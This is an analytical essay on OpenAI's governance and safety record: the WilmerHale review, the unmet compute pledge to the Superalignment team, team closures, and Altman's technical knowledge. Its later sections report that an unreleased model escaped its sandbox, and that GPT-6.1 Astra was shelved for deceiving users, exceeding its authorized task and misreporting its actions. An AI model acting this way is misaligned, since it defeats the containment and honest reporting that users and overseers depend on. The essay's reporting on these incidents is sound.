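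Altman rejoined the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers.

Many people took the result as an acquittal. Bloomberg Law, for example, ran the headline *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), although in the article's first sentence he is cleared only of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired."

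Some people doubted the review before it ended. Simon Gaugush, a lawyer and former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law in December 2023 that it "feels more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He was judging OpenAI's motives, since nobody outside had seen any of the work. A commenter in *An OA update*, an online forum discussion from around the end of the review, said they had heard that the investigators were looking narrowly at the firing and offering witnesses no confidentiality.

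This account is secondhand, and the complaint about scope only partly fits OpenAI's description, which includes wider problems with management. The complaint about confidentiality would be more serious if true, because Altman was running the company again and employees would have been criticizing their boss without any assurance that he wouldn't find out. OpenAI says that many employees cooperated and that the committee gave WilmerHale the "resources and authority" for a comprehensive review.

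### Findings that nobody wrote down

For two years, journalists assumed that a written report existed and that OpenAI had not published it. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had published only a summary. Shortly before the New Yorker article came out, PYMNTS, a payments news site, still wrote that OpenAI had not made the report public.

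Farrow and Marantz found that WilmerHale's review produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of their article. WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, Farrow told The Verge, and all that emerged was a press release of about 800 words. In that release, OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale had "briefed the Special Committee several times" but did not mention a report.

According to Farrow, many legal experts considered the lack of a written report extraordinary, and many people inside the company were shocked. It probably surprised lawyers who advise boards less. In December 2023, Bloomberg Law had treated it as an open question whether WilmerHale would write a report. Jason de Bretteville, one such lawyer, explained that boards like to use law firms because attorney-client privilege protects the problems the firms identify. Privilege lets a client withhold confidential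 legal advice from its opponents in court. De Bretteville added that publicizing the findings of an internal investigation generally does a company no good.

This is a better explanation for keeping a report secret than for not writing one, since privilege would normally cover a written report to the directors too. But a written report can leak, and OpenAI's secrets often had. A company that publishes the convenient parts of its lawyers' work also risks a judge ordering it to hand over the rest. OpenAI did publish a summary, and without a full report it had less that a judge could order it to disclose.

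Farrow compared the review with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, a private company where the dispute was over whether the directors could believe the chief executive. Enron and WorldCom were listed companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals, costing their shareholders fortunes.

Starbucks is a closer comparison in one respect, because it was a working company with a reputation to repair. After Starbucks was accused of racial bias, the law firm Covington & Burling published a civil rights audit of the chain. But an audit of how a company treats people is easier to publish than a judgment of one man's honesty, and witnesses might say less about their boss if they expected to see it in print. That is a decent reason not to publish everything WilmerHale heard, but a much weaker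 reason not to write the findings down for OpenAI's own directors.

### What later directors, courts and investors can learn

Directors who joined after the review had no report to read, so they needed someone to tell them what WilmerHale had found. It is unclear whether anyone did. Farrow asked whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing. Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received it. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was "simply a lie."

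Farrow thinks Altman's answer was untrue but allows that he may have been misinformed. Altman did say "I believe," and the subject of an investigation isn't the best person to ask about who heard the results. But he had served on the board with these directors for two years. Farrow also said some board members were already complaining that the briefing should have happened, which suggests that at least some never got it.

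Board members' memories are a poor substitute for a written report. Summers resigned in November 2025 after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, GeekWire reported, so Taylor is the only member of the review committee still on the board. His account differed slightly from the official summary from the start. He told reporters that trust had broken down between the old board and "Sam and Greg," according to OODA Loop, while OpenAI's summary describes a breakdown with Altman alone. He also said the review had concluded that the directors "acted in good faith," a phrase that is not in the summary. The differences are minor, but without a written report nobody can check which version is closer to what WilmerHale told him.

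Courts are in a better position because they can obtain the underlying evidence. In July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing, as reported in MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing in Musk* (2025). An old email does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. OpenAI and WilmerHale kept the lawyers' conclusions off paper by choosing oral briefings, but the messages and witnesses still existed, and many of them later appeared in Musk's lawsuit. A regulator could seek the same evidence, though it would have to repeat much of WilmerHale's work.

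OpenAI got little use out of the review in court. According to PYMNTS, Musk argued that the company would present a one-sided summary of the findings while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence. He also feared that jurors would defer to a famous law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed to keep the review out of evidence. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She also saw no basis for admitting the press release. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the review to bolster its case, the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself."

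The judge did not rule that WilmerHale had done a bad job, and OpenAI might well have lost the argument even with a written report. In the same order, she was also strict with Musk, excluding Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal article about the firing as hearsay.

Investors have the least information. Farrow told The Verge that several who had fought for Altman's return now think they should have worried more, and would have if they had known the full claims against him. The review was a chance to tell them. If OpenAI goes public, Farrow said, shareholders could demand the documents behind the review under section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets them ask to inspect company records. But they can only inspect records that exist, and OpenAI could claim privilege over any notes its lawyers kept.

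Farrow mentioned stricter rules on written public records of internal investigations as one possible remedy. Such rules would have stopped OpenAI from handling the review as it did. They would also give companies a reason to investigate less, since de Bretteville's clients choose law firms partly for the secrecy. Requiring companies to give every director a written report, without publishing it, would avoid much of that problem and would have settled the dispute over who heard what.

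### Whether he had to go, and whether he told the truth

WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," meaning the directors did not have to fire him. It also found that they had "broad discretion," meaning they were allowed to. Neither finding settles whether he had misled them, because a board can dismiss an honest chief executive it no longer trusts or keep a dishonest one because replacing him would do more harm.

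OpenAI came closest to addressing honesty when it said WilmerHale had concluded that the old board's "consistently candid" announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales." This probably means only that the directors had given their real reason and were not hiding another one, such as a financial scandal or an alarming technical advance. Altman's critics could take it as an endorsement of the accusation, but the directors could have been sincere and still have been wrong about Altman.

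WilmerHale thought Altman did not have to go, but this doesn't show whether it found that he had lied to his directors about safety approvals, because OpenAI never said what the firm thought would make removal mandatory. If only a crime or a serious breach of duty would have been enough, Altman could have told the directors a number of falsehoods and still passed the review. His defenders can argue that the firm can't have found such lies, since any chief executive who told them would have to go, but this assumes that WilmerHale applied that standard.

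More tellingly, OpenAI did not announce that Altman had been truthful. The old board had publicly accused him only of lacking candor, and the company had good reason to clear him of that charge if its lawyers' findings allowed it. WilmerHale may have declined to decide, as lawyers sometimes do when witnesses contradict each other. Either way, Altman's supporters cannot cite the review as proof that he was honest.

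The finding about safety is also narrow. OpenAI said the treatment of investors, customers and business partners had not caused the firing, but its list left out the directors, who said Altman had misled them. Toner, for example, could be right that Altman misreported the safety approvals for GPT-4's features even if nobody on the board thought the model was dangerous. WilmerHale could then also be right that worries about the product did not lead to the firing. Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman," but he did not say whether the directors had been right to stop trusting him.

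## The safety teams, the computing pledge and the "vibes" answer

WilmerHale found that worries about product safety had not led the directors to fire Altman. But many of OpenAI's safety researchers left after he returned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) counted at least eight who had left by May 2024, including Sutskever. Altman's answer in the New Yorker article, as quoted by Tech Brew, was "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff."

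The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* presents this as Altman's explanation of why so many safety researchers had left. Farrow and Marantz also pressed him on whether the work still mattered to him. He insisted it was still a priority, but in the passage thezvi quotes, he promises only "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects."

The other famous quotation came after the reporters asked to interview OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, which means preventing AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. A company representative asked what they meant by the term and then said, "That's not, like, a thing." He may have meant only that nobody at OpenAI uses the phrase. thezvi has some sympathy for him, since it isn't a standard term, but thinks anyone speaking for OpenAI should know what it means.

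Altman had shown impatience with the field before. In an interview posted as *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he complained that "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they intend when they imagine what AGI will be like. But he also called the worst outcome "lights out for all of us" and said he wanted to see much more safety and alignment work. The person who posted the transcript thought the real disagreement was over how hard it is to prevent extreme accidents, which people can argue about with evidence.

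By June 2025 Altman sounded much less worried. Farrow and Marantz write that he still called alignment unsolved but compared it to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

### The promise of July 2023

Two years earlier, OpenAI had discussed existential safety in its own announcements. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, wrote that AI much smarter than people could lead to "human extinction," and that nobody yet knew how to control it. They were starting a team to solve the problem within four years.

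Sutskever and Leike reasoned that developers train models partly by having people judge the output, and people will not be able to judge the work of a far more intelligent system. They therefore wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher and run it on a vast amount of computing power, so that it could do the rest of the research. They would first need a way to train it on tasks too hard for people to assess, using other AI systems to help with the assessment. They would also search its behavior and internal workings for problems. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them.

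The work required a lot of chips, so the promise of computing power was central to the plan. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike called this "not a small amount" at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than $1 billion.

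The pledge also helped OpenAI keep its staff. Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize for alignment research, but in spring 2023 he argued for a team inside the company instead. Leike told the reporters that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool." Researchers who stayed because of the promise had given up other jobs, so they had more reason to complain than they would have had over an ordinary budget change.

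### What the team got

Kahn, citing about half a dozen sources, reported in Fortune that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the pledged 20 percent. The team drew on the company's regular computing budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down.

Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." Some of the four may also have talked to Kahn, but the team had only about 25 members, so four people are a fair share of those who would know.

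Taken at face value, 1 to 2 percent is a twentieth to a tenth of what OpenAI promised. If the full pledge was worth $1 billion, the team was on course to get $50 million to $100 million. Though large for a team of 25, that sum was small for a plan that depended on running automated researchers on an enormous scale. If the percentages count chips without allowing for their age, the team's real share of computing power was even smaller.

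OpenAI's wording complicates the comparison. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and described three ways of reading it.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | What 1–2% amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | A twentieth to a tenth |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% | A fifth to two-fifths |
| 1–2% a year for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | All of it |

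Under the last reading, OpenAI was keeping its pledge in 2023 and 2024 and would have had to give the team 14 to 17 percent in the fourth year, but it closed the team after about ten months.

The two percentages may also refer to different totals. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023, while the sources' estimate was a share of the company's computing power, presumably when they worked there. If the total had doubled by then, 2 percent of it would equal 4 percent of the July 2023 amount. But the total would have had to grow at least tenfold within a year for 2 percent to satisfy the pledge. Kahn's sources also said the team's share was nowhere near 20 percent of the July 2023 amount.

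A more promising defense is that OpenAI did not promise all the computing power to this team. In the fuller version of the pledge, OpenAI dedicates it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment," and in the next sentence the company expects "many teams to contribute." The four years also run until July 2027. OpenAI has far more computing power now than it had in 2023, so a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a modest part of today's total, and the company may already have used that much on alignment. It could show this by publishing one figure. But researchers who saw the announcement in 2023 would not have read the pledge this way, because the opening paragraph mentions the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence.

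OpenAI did not respond to Kahn in 2024. In 2026 it disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for work that made money. Even if OpenAI is right, the team could have received 1 or 2 percent of the company's chips for some other reason.

Inside OpenAI, Leike complained to Mira Murati about the shortage, and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, Farrow and Marantz write. Altman may have known that in July 2023 and let OpenAI make a promise he did not expect it to keep, or he may have found out later and broken a promise he had meant. There is no good evidence for either account. Sutskever and Leike, who wrote the announcement, evidently thought the figure was realistic or at least worth holding the company to.

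Other executives were also responsible. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team that its requests for chips had been denied, and Murati took part in the decisions. She had supplied most of the evidence against Altman in Sutskever's memos, yet she helped refuse chips to the team Sutskever led. Altman could presumably have overruled them both.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips, never came back to work. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. Both accounts can be true, and in either case the team had depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company, which he lost by voting to fire Altman.

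Even so, in December 2023 the team published useful experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. This was a small version of the problem people would face in controlling AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The closures and the people who left

In less than two years, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on safety or the company's mission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

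- Superalignment, May 2024. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams.
- AGI Readiness, October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led it, left the company.
- Mission Alignment, February 2026. OpenAI disbanded it after 16 months.

The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, which makes the list look like a continuous retreat. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon disputed this after the New Yorker article came out. In posts reproduced by thezvi, roon wrote that OpenAI still had an alignment team and that it was one of the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programs. Roon added that teams usually close because of people, not because the company has given up on their work. That explanation fits Superalignment, which lost both its leaders in a week, and possibly AGI Readiness.

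Someone then asked roon whether members of the team did what most people would consider existential safety work under another name. "No more or less than the original superalignment team," roon answered, and listed work on deceptive behavior and on supervising models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. roon works on the team, so is well placed to know but also has a reason to defend it. thezvi accepts that the work is worth doing but thinks it mostly improves current models and is not a serious plan for controlling superintelligence. He says the same about the original team, so in his view OpenAI closed an effort that was never going to work.

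Leike gave his reasons in a series of posts on May 17, 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes struggling for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left around then, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and no longer believed it could handle AGI responsibly. Dario Amodei, who left in 2020, later spoke of dishonesty.

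"Vibes" is a poor summary of these reasons because neither Leike nor Kokotajlo described a clash of tastes. Leike complained about chips and priorities, and Kokotajlo questioned whether OpenAI's leaders were fit to handle AGI. Brundage's departure is less useful as a test because The Next Web gives its date but not his reasons. The date alone doesn't show whether he left because the team was closing or OpenAI closed the team because he was leaving.

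Altman's remark makes more sense as a disagreement about methods. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They then described an approach that, in Kahn's summary, put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Somebody who thought the theories mattered most might well have left over that, but Leike is a bad example. He and Sutskever had called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and planned to study much of it by experimenting on existing models, and they needed the chips for those experiments.

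Altman's tastes could still have played a part. If he didn't care for this kind of research, the executives under him may have noticed and felt free to turn down the researchers' requests. "Vibes" would then partly explain the departures, but by giving that answer Altman would also have more or less admitted that his tastes affected how the researchers were treated.

Leike also had a dispute with Altman about candor. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal described Altman's idea for a $5 trillion to $7 trillion chip venture, and many employees learned of it from the article. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that he had "looped in" the safety teams. Leike sent him a message urging him not to falsely suggest that they had approved the plan. Teams can be told about a plan without approving it, so Altman's words may have been accurate and still left the wrong impression. Leike did not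 mention the episode in the parting posts that Kahn quotes.

Many of the others who left said little. Kahn reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would fix it, and that OpenAI had never used it. Until he said so, researchers who spoke about their safety concerns risked losing a lot of money, so the silence of those who left is hard to interpret.

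### The line in the tax return

Farrow and Marantz also reported, partly correctly, that OpenAI had dropped safety from its "most significant activities" on the form that American nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

In the first answer on the form, a nonprofit briefly describes its "mission or most significant activities." OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 gave a long answer, which included building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." The 2024 return gave the mission in one sentence, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Altman signed the 2024 return on November 17, 2025, exactly two years after the board fired him.

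The word "safely" did disappear, and Fortune (2026) was also correct that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement. But that part of the form is not for a list of activities, and OpenAI filled it in with a mission, as it had the year before. The sentence was not new either, because it is nearly the same as the one at the start of OpenAI's 2018 charter.

The filing still mentions safety repeatedly on the next page, where the nonprofit has to describe what it accomplished. OpenAI lists grants for alignment and safety research, the Safety and Security Committee that Zico Kolter chairs, a method of teaching models the text of safety rules, and two papers on testing models by attacking them. The description ends with a reference to AI that is "safe, effective, and productive."

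Willison (2026), a programmer who compared OpenAI's mission statements from 2016 to 2024 on his blog, pointed out that the line still has some importance because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption. The other deletion may matter more to that judgment. OpenAI had used the phrase about financial return since its founding, but dropped it from a tax return that Altman signed three weeks after the company completed its restructuring.

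The return is weak evidence of what OpenAI's researchers were doing, because nearly all the research took place in the company the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit itself had one employee in 2024 and gave away about $7.6 million.

### A fellowship on the day of the article

OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship on social media at 12:12 p.m. on April 6, 2026, a few hours after The New Yorker published the investigation. Farrow pointed out the timing.

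OpenAI almost certainly planned the program before that morning. Its announcement already included an application form and a list of research areas, and offered fellows desks in Berkeley with another organization, Constellation (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI could easily have chosen the day of the announcement with the article in mind. Farrow and Marantz had interviewed Altman and asked the company to respond to their findings, so it knew an article was coming.

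The fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Outside researchers get a stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI, and each is expected to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. The subjects include overseeing AI agents and the misuse of AI in especially dangerous fields. Fellows can study the models that OpenAI sells but get no access to its internal systems. The superalignment team worked inside the company and could at least ask for chips to experiment on models that nobody outside had seen. The Next Web similarly wrote that the program sends safety questions to people outside OpenAI and does not restore what the company had closed.

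### Slowing down in 2026

OpenAI did much more about safety that summer. On August 18 it said it was pausing some of its work on new models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where researchers test it, and that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

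Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment," according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public. For that week, at least, Altman was the more cautious of the two, which the New Yorker article would not have led readers to expect.

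Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20 percent to computing costs. This spending goes to watching models at work, whereas the 20 percent pledged in 2023 was for alignment research. But OpenAI's acceptance of the overhead shows that it can find computing power for safety when it thinks it has to.

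Some models were not paused for very long. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, and that demand was so heavy the company stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Around then, Altman told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A company short of chips loses less by slowing down, and Altman was also under pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, since employees had been resigning and former researchers' warnings had spread widely online.

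Then, on September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized task and whether it reported what it had done. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

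This is the best evidence that safety work at OpenAI still matters. Alignment tests stopped a finished product a few weeks before its launch, and deception is one of the things the superalignment team wanted to learn to detect. It is weaker evidence of Altman's motives. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so an executive unconcerned about human extinction might have made the same decision. The news came out a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump about safety, and OpenAI had already put off its IPO, so it had less to lose from a delay. The August pause is better evidence of his motives, because it affected models that OpenAI was still training and had not yet offered to any customer.

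OpenAI has also made a broader promise, in a policy statement, to work for international agreement on "determining when and how development should slow or stop." The same statement cites Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, as calling for "extreme caution" about AI that improves itself. Both passages concern existential safety by any ordinary definition, regardless of what the company's representative called it in the spring.

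OpenAI's list of publications is harder to use as evidence because it mixes different kinds of safety work. In autumn 2026, its *Safety* news page included a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers. Both are worthwhile, but only the first has much to do with losing control of AI.

GPT-6.2 followed about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved the earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, is dated November 17 and has a section on a form of deception. A day later the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it protects against dangerous models during research, while its own staff use them and after release. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It relies on aligning the model, keeping it in a sandbox, blocking harmful uses and monitoring what it does. Only alignment,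 the problem Sutskever and Leike had hoped to solve by July 2027, would stop a model from pursuing the wrong things, while the other protections limit the damage if it does.

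## What insiders say about Altman's technical knowledge

Farrow and Marantz write that Altman is "not a technical savant." According to many people around him, he "lacks extensive expertise in coding or machine learning," the technique of getting software to learn from examples, which is how OpenAI makes its models. Several engineers remembered him "misusing or confusing basic technical terms." Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s coworkers say he lacks experience* quotes the passage. As OpenAI's most senior leader, Altman helps decide how much it matters when tests find that a new model deceives people, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

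Coverage of the article conflated the claims that Altman is not a researcher, that he gets basic terms wrong, and that he pretends to know more than he does. Only pretending would be dishonest, and that claim has the least evidence.

### From "extensive expertise" to "no clue"

Hardly anyone disputes that Altman is not a researcher. Farrow told The Verge that Altman was "obviously" not a technologist but "a business person." Altman used the same term at the trial in May 2026, when he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person," ABC7 News reported. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI’s research* says the company has felt like a one-man brand, although Altman does not build its technology. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, are responsible for that.

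The claim about basic terms is harder to assess. The engineers and the terms aren't identified in the quoted sentences, and "multiple" could mean two people or twenty. Farrow and Marantz talked to more than 100 people, so they probably had decent grounds for writing "many," but a reader can't check that and Altman can't really answer it. Even the ping-pong story is easier to assess, since it includes what he apparently claimed and how badly he then played.

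This accusation should be easier to test than most. Altman has been talking about AI in public for more than ten years, and if he often confuses basic terms, some of the mistakes should be on record. The outlets that repeated the claim gave no examples. The engineers may have been thinking of private meetings, where he would have been less prepared, but in that case their word is the only evidence.

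It also matters which terms he confused. An executive might say that a model has a trillion tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, when he means a trillion parameters, the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Engineers would wince, and a listener might conclude that he had no idea how the model worked, or only that he was tired. It would be more worrying if someone who approves releases confused a test of what a model can do with a test of what it tends to do.

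The claims became stronger as other outlets retold them. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman's Coworkers Say He Can Barely Code*, dropped the word "extensive" and wrote that Altman lacks experience in both programming and machine learning. "Can barely code" is a much stronger claim than the magazine's, since many competent programmers lack extensive expertise. Republic World's *Inside OpenAI* was more careful and noted that not everyone at the company shares these concerns. IBTimes UK's *Selling Blind* said in its headline that Altman "Has No Clue How AI Tech Works." The article said that developers had recalled "specific instances" but described none. It also put OpenAI's value at $80 billion, less than a tenth of what investors had just agreed to.

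Other journalists apparently thought the subject was minor. Tom's Guide's *‘Almost a sociopathic lack of concern’* lists the five biggest revelations in the New Yorker article and leaves out Altman's technical knowledge.

### What his own history shows

Wilkins writes that Altman studied computer science at Stanford and left after two years. At the trial, according to The Mendocino Voice, he described himself as a "nerdy kid" who spent a lot of time on the family computer. After leaving Stanford, he ran Loopt, a software company. This background makes it unlikely that he can't program at all, but it is weak evidence of how well he understands machine learning, because he left university long before anyone had built a language model like GPT.

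In a more recent post, from early 2026, Altman described building an app with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (Fortune, 2026). He found it "very fun" until he asked Codex to suggest new features and at least a couple of its ideas were better than his own. "I felt a little useless, and it was sad," he wrote. The post doesn't show how well he codes, since Codex writes the code, but it does show that he uses his company's product for real work and can admit when it outdoes him. Coding agents also make the question of whether he can code less interesting than it would have been a few years ago.

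Altman has argued that founders need less technical skill than they used to. On stage with Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, he recalled that people in Silicon Valley used to make fun of founders who had only ideas, and he celebrated "the revenge of the idea guys." He said technical talent was still very important, but he now wanted to fund people who understand their users deeply and "can't code at all," according to Axios' *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026). In February he had also encouraged people without technical backgrounds to apply to OpenAI, where they could help recruit researchers, according to Fortune (2026). This opinion is convenient for someone with his background, but an odd one to publicize if he wants people to think he is an engineer.

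### Whether he poses as an expert

In the passages these outlets quote, nobody accuses Altman of passing himself off as a researcher. Wilkins comes closest, arguing that Altman has cultivated the image of a technical visionary and that this image gets him out of trouble that would ruin other entrepreneurs. This is plausible, because people tend to defer to someone they consider a genius. But the quotations Wilkins offers in support are about other things. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Altman "sets up structures that, on paper, constrain him" and gets rid of them when the time comes. That is a serious complaint about broken commitments, but it doesn't depend on how much Altman knows about technology. Wilkins, not Wainwright, connected it with "papering over technical shortcomings."

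Other people did much to create the image. Where's Your Ed At's *Silicon Valley's False Prophet*, a hostile newsletter essay, complains that Altman's contemporaries have called him a genius for years without explaining why. It cites Paul Graham's remark that you could parachute Altman onto an island of cannibals and find him king five years later. Graham was praising Altman's ambition and talent for survival, not his engineering ability.

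When the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman about the most common misconception of venture capital, Altman said it was that investors are visionaries who know what is going to happen. He said good investors find original thinkers and back them. "You can't just be the smartest person all the time," he told Conversations with Tyler (2019). This modest remark about investors fits the way he has run OpenAI, though it doesn't prove that he is modest about AI.

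There is better evidence that he exaggerates what the technology can do. Farrow told The Verge that Altman had promoted the story of a person who cured a dog's cancer with ChatGPT, which "simply did not happen." The owner's conversations with ChatGPT helped guide some researchers who then did the work, but Altman's version left them out. This is only one anecdote, but people can check it, unlike the claims about confused terms.

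Farrow also said that credible technologists consider Altman's timeline for AI "way off." He had in mind blog posts predicting that superintelligence would arrive soon, followed by cures for cancer and travel to other planets. These predictions are weaker evidence of ignorance or dishonesty. Researchers disagree widely about timelines, and four months after Farrow spoke, OpenAI was slowing its training because a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking. The Next Web reported that Altman has also backed away from some of his boldest predictions. He once warned that AI would eliminate whole classes of jobs, but he now says he is delighted to have been wrong about its short-term effect on entry-level work.

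Critics who call Altman both ignorant and dishonest have a problem: the less he knows about machine learning, the more of his false statements about it could be honest errors. For example, he may have misled people about what ChatGPT contributed to the dog's treatment, or he may have repeated a mistake because he didn't understand it. But the accusations that got him fired don't depend on technical knowledge. One was that he told directors the safety board had approved features it had not, and he could know whether the board had approved them without understanding machine learning.

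### What the job requires

In the interview with WNYC Studios, David Remnick asked Marantz what Altman brings to the company if he is no great genius at the science. Marantz answered that Altman, like every entrepreneur, brings technical talent and investors together in a solvent company. He didn't find that especially remarkable, but he found Altman's manner unusual. Musk or Jeff Bezos would force their way to power, he said, while Altman is quiet and thoughtful and seems conscientious. Marantz said someone once called Altman "the Michael Jordan of listening," a remark he and Farrow left out of the article.

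That skill probably helped OpenAI more than a doctorate would have, because it helped Altman recruit researchers. But it is also hard for experts to judge how much a gifted listener understands. Marantz said that Altman reflects back what people want to hear, and a researcher who hears his own opinions repeated back coherently may overestimate how well Altman understands them. This could explain why some colleagues thought Altman was brilliant while others noticed that he got the terms wrong.

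Altman also has to keep researchers working together. In 2023 he said that once the most promising line of research became clear, OpenAI persuaded "almost the entire research brain trust to get behind it," which eventually led to ChatGPT, Fortune (2023) reported. He said big technology companies instead start with a product and later add a research lab that doesn't work very well. At the Musk trial, he said that Musk had not understood "how to run a good research lab" and had demotivated some staff. According to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*, Greg Brockman testified that Musk had belittled one researcher so badly that the person nearly left the field. That researcher later became central to the work behind ChatGPT.

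By this standard, Altman's results are mixed. His choice of Pachocki as director of research in 2023 has held up well, but he handled the promotion badly, and he lost Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Jan Leike. Tom's Guide describes supporters who credit him with OpenAI's growth and call him highly effective at the speed the industry demands. This praise is for his management and doesn't show how well he can tell good research from bad.

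The stronger objection to a chief executive without technical training concerns releases. Republic World reports that some insiders care about whether Altman understands the technology well enough to make critical decisions, whether or not he can code. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said in September 2026 that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That approach requires someone who can interpret the safety evidence, which makes the insiders' concern more pressing.

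Some of that reading requires only basic statistics. If a team runs a new model 300 times and never catches it deceiving anyone, the model may still be deceptive. One that deceives people once in every 100 runs would have about a 5 percent chance of passing this test (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), and one that does so once in every 1,000 runs would have about a 74 percent chance. If each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users gave the second model a single task, it would deceive about 900,000 people in a week. An executive who can't program could follow this calculation, but he would have to think to ask how many times the team ran the model.

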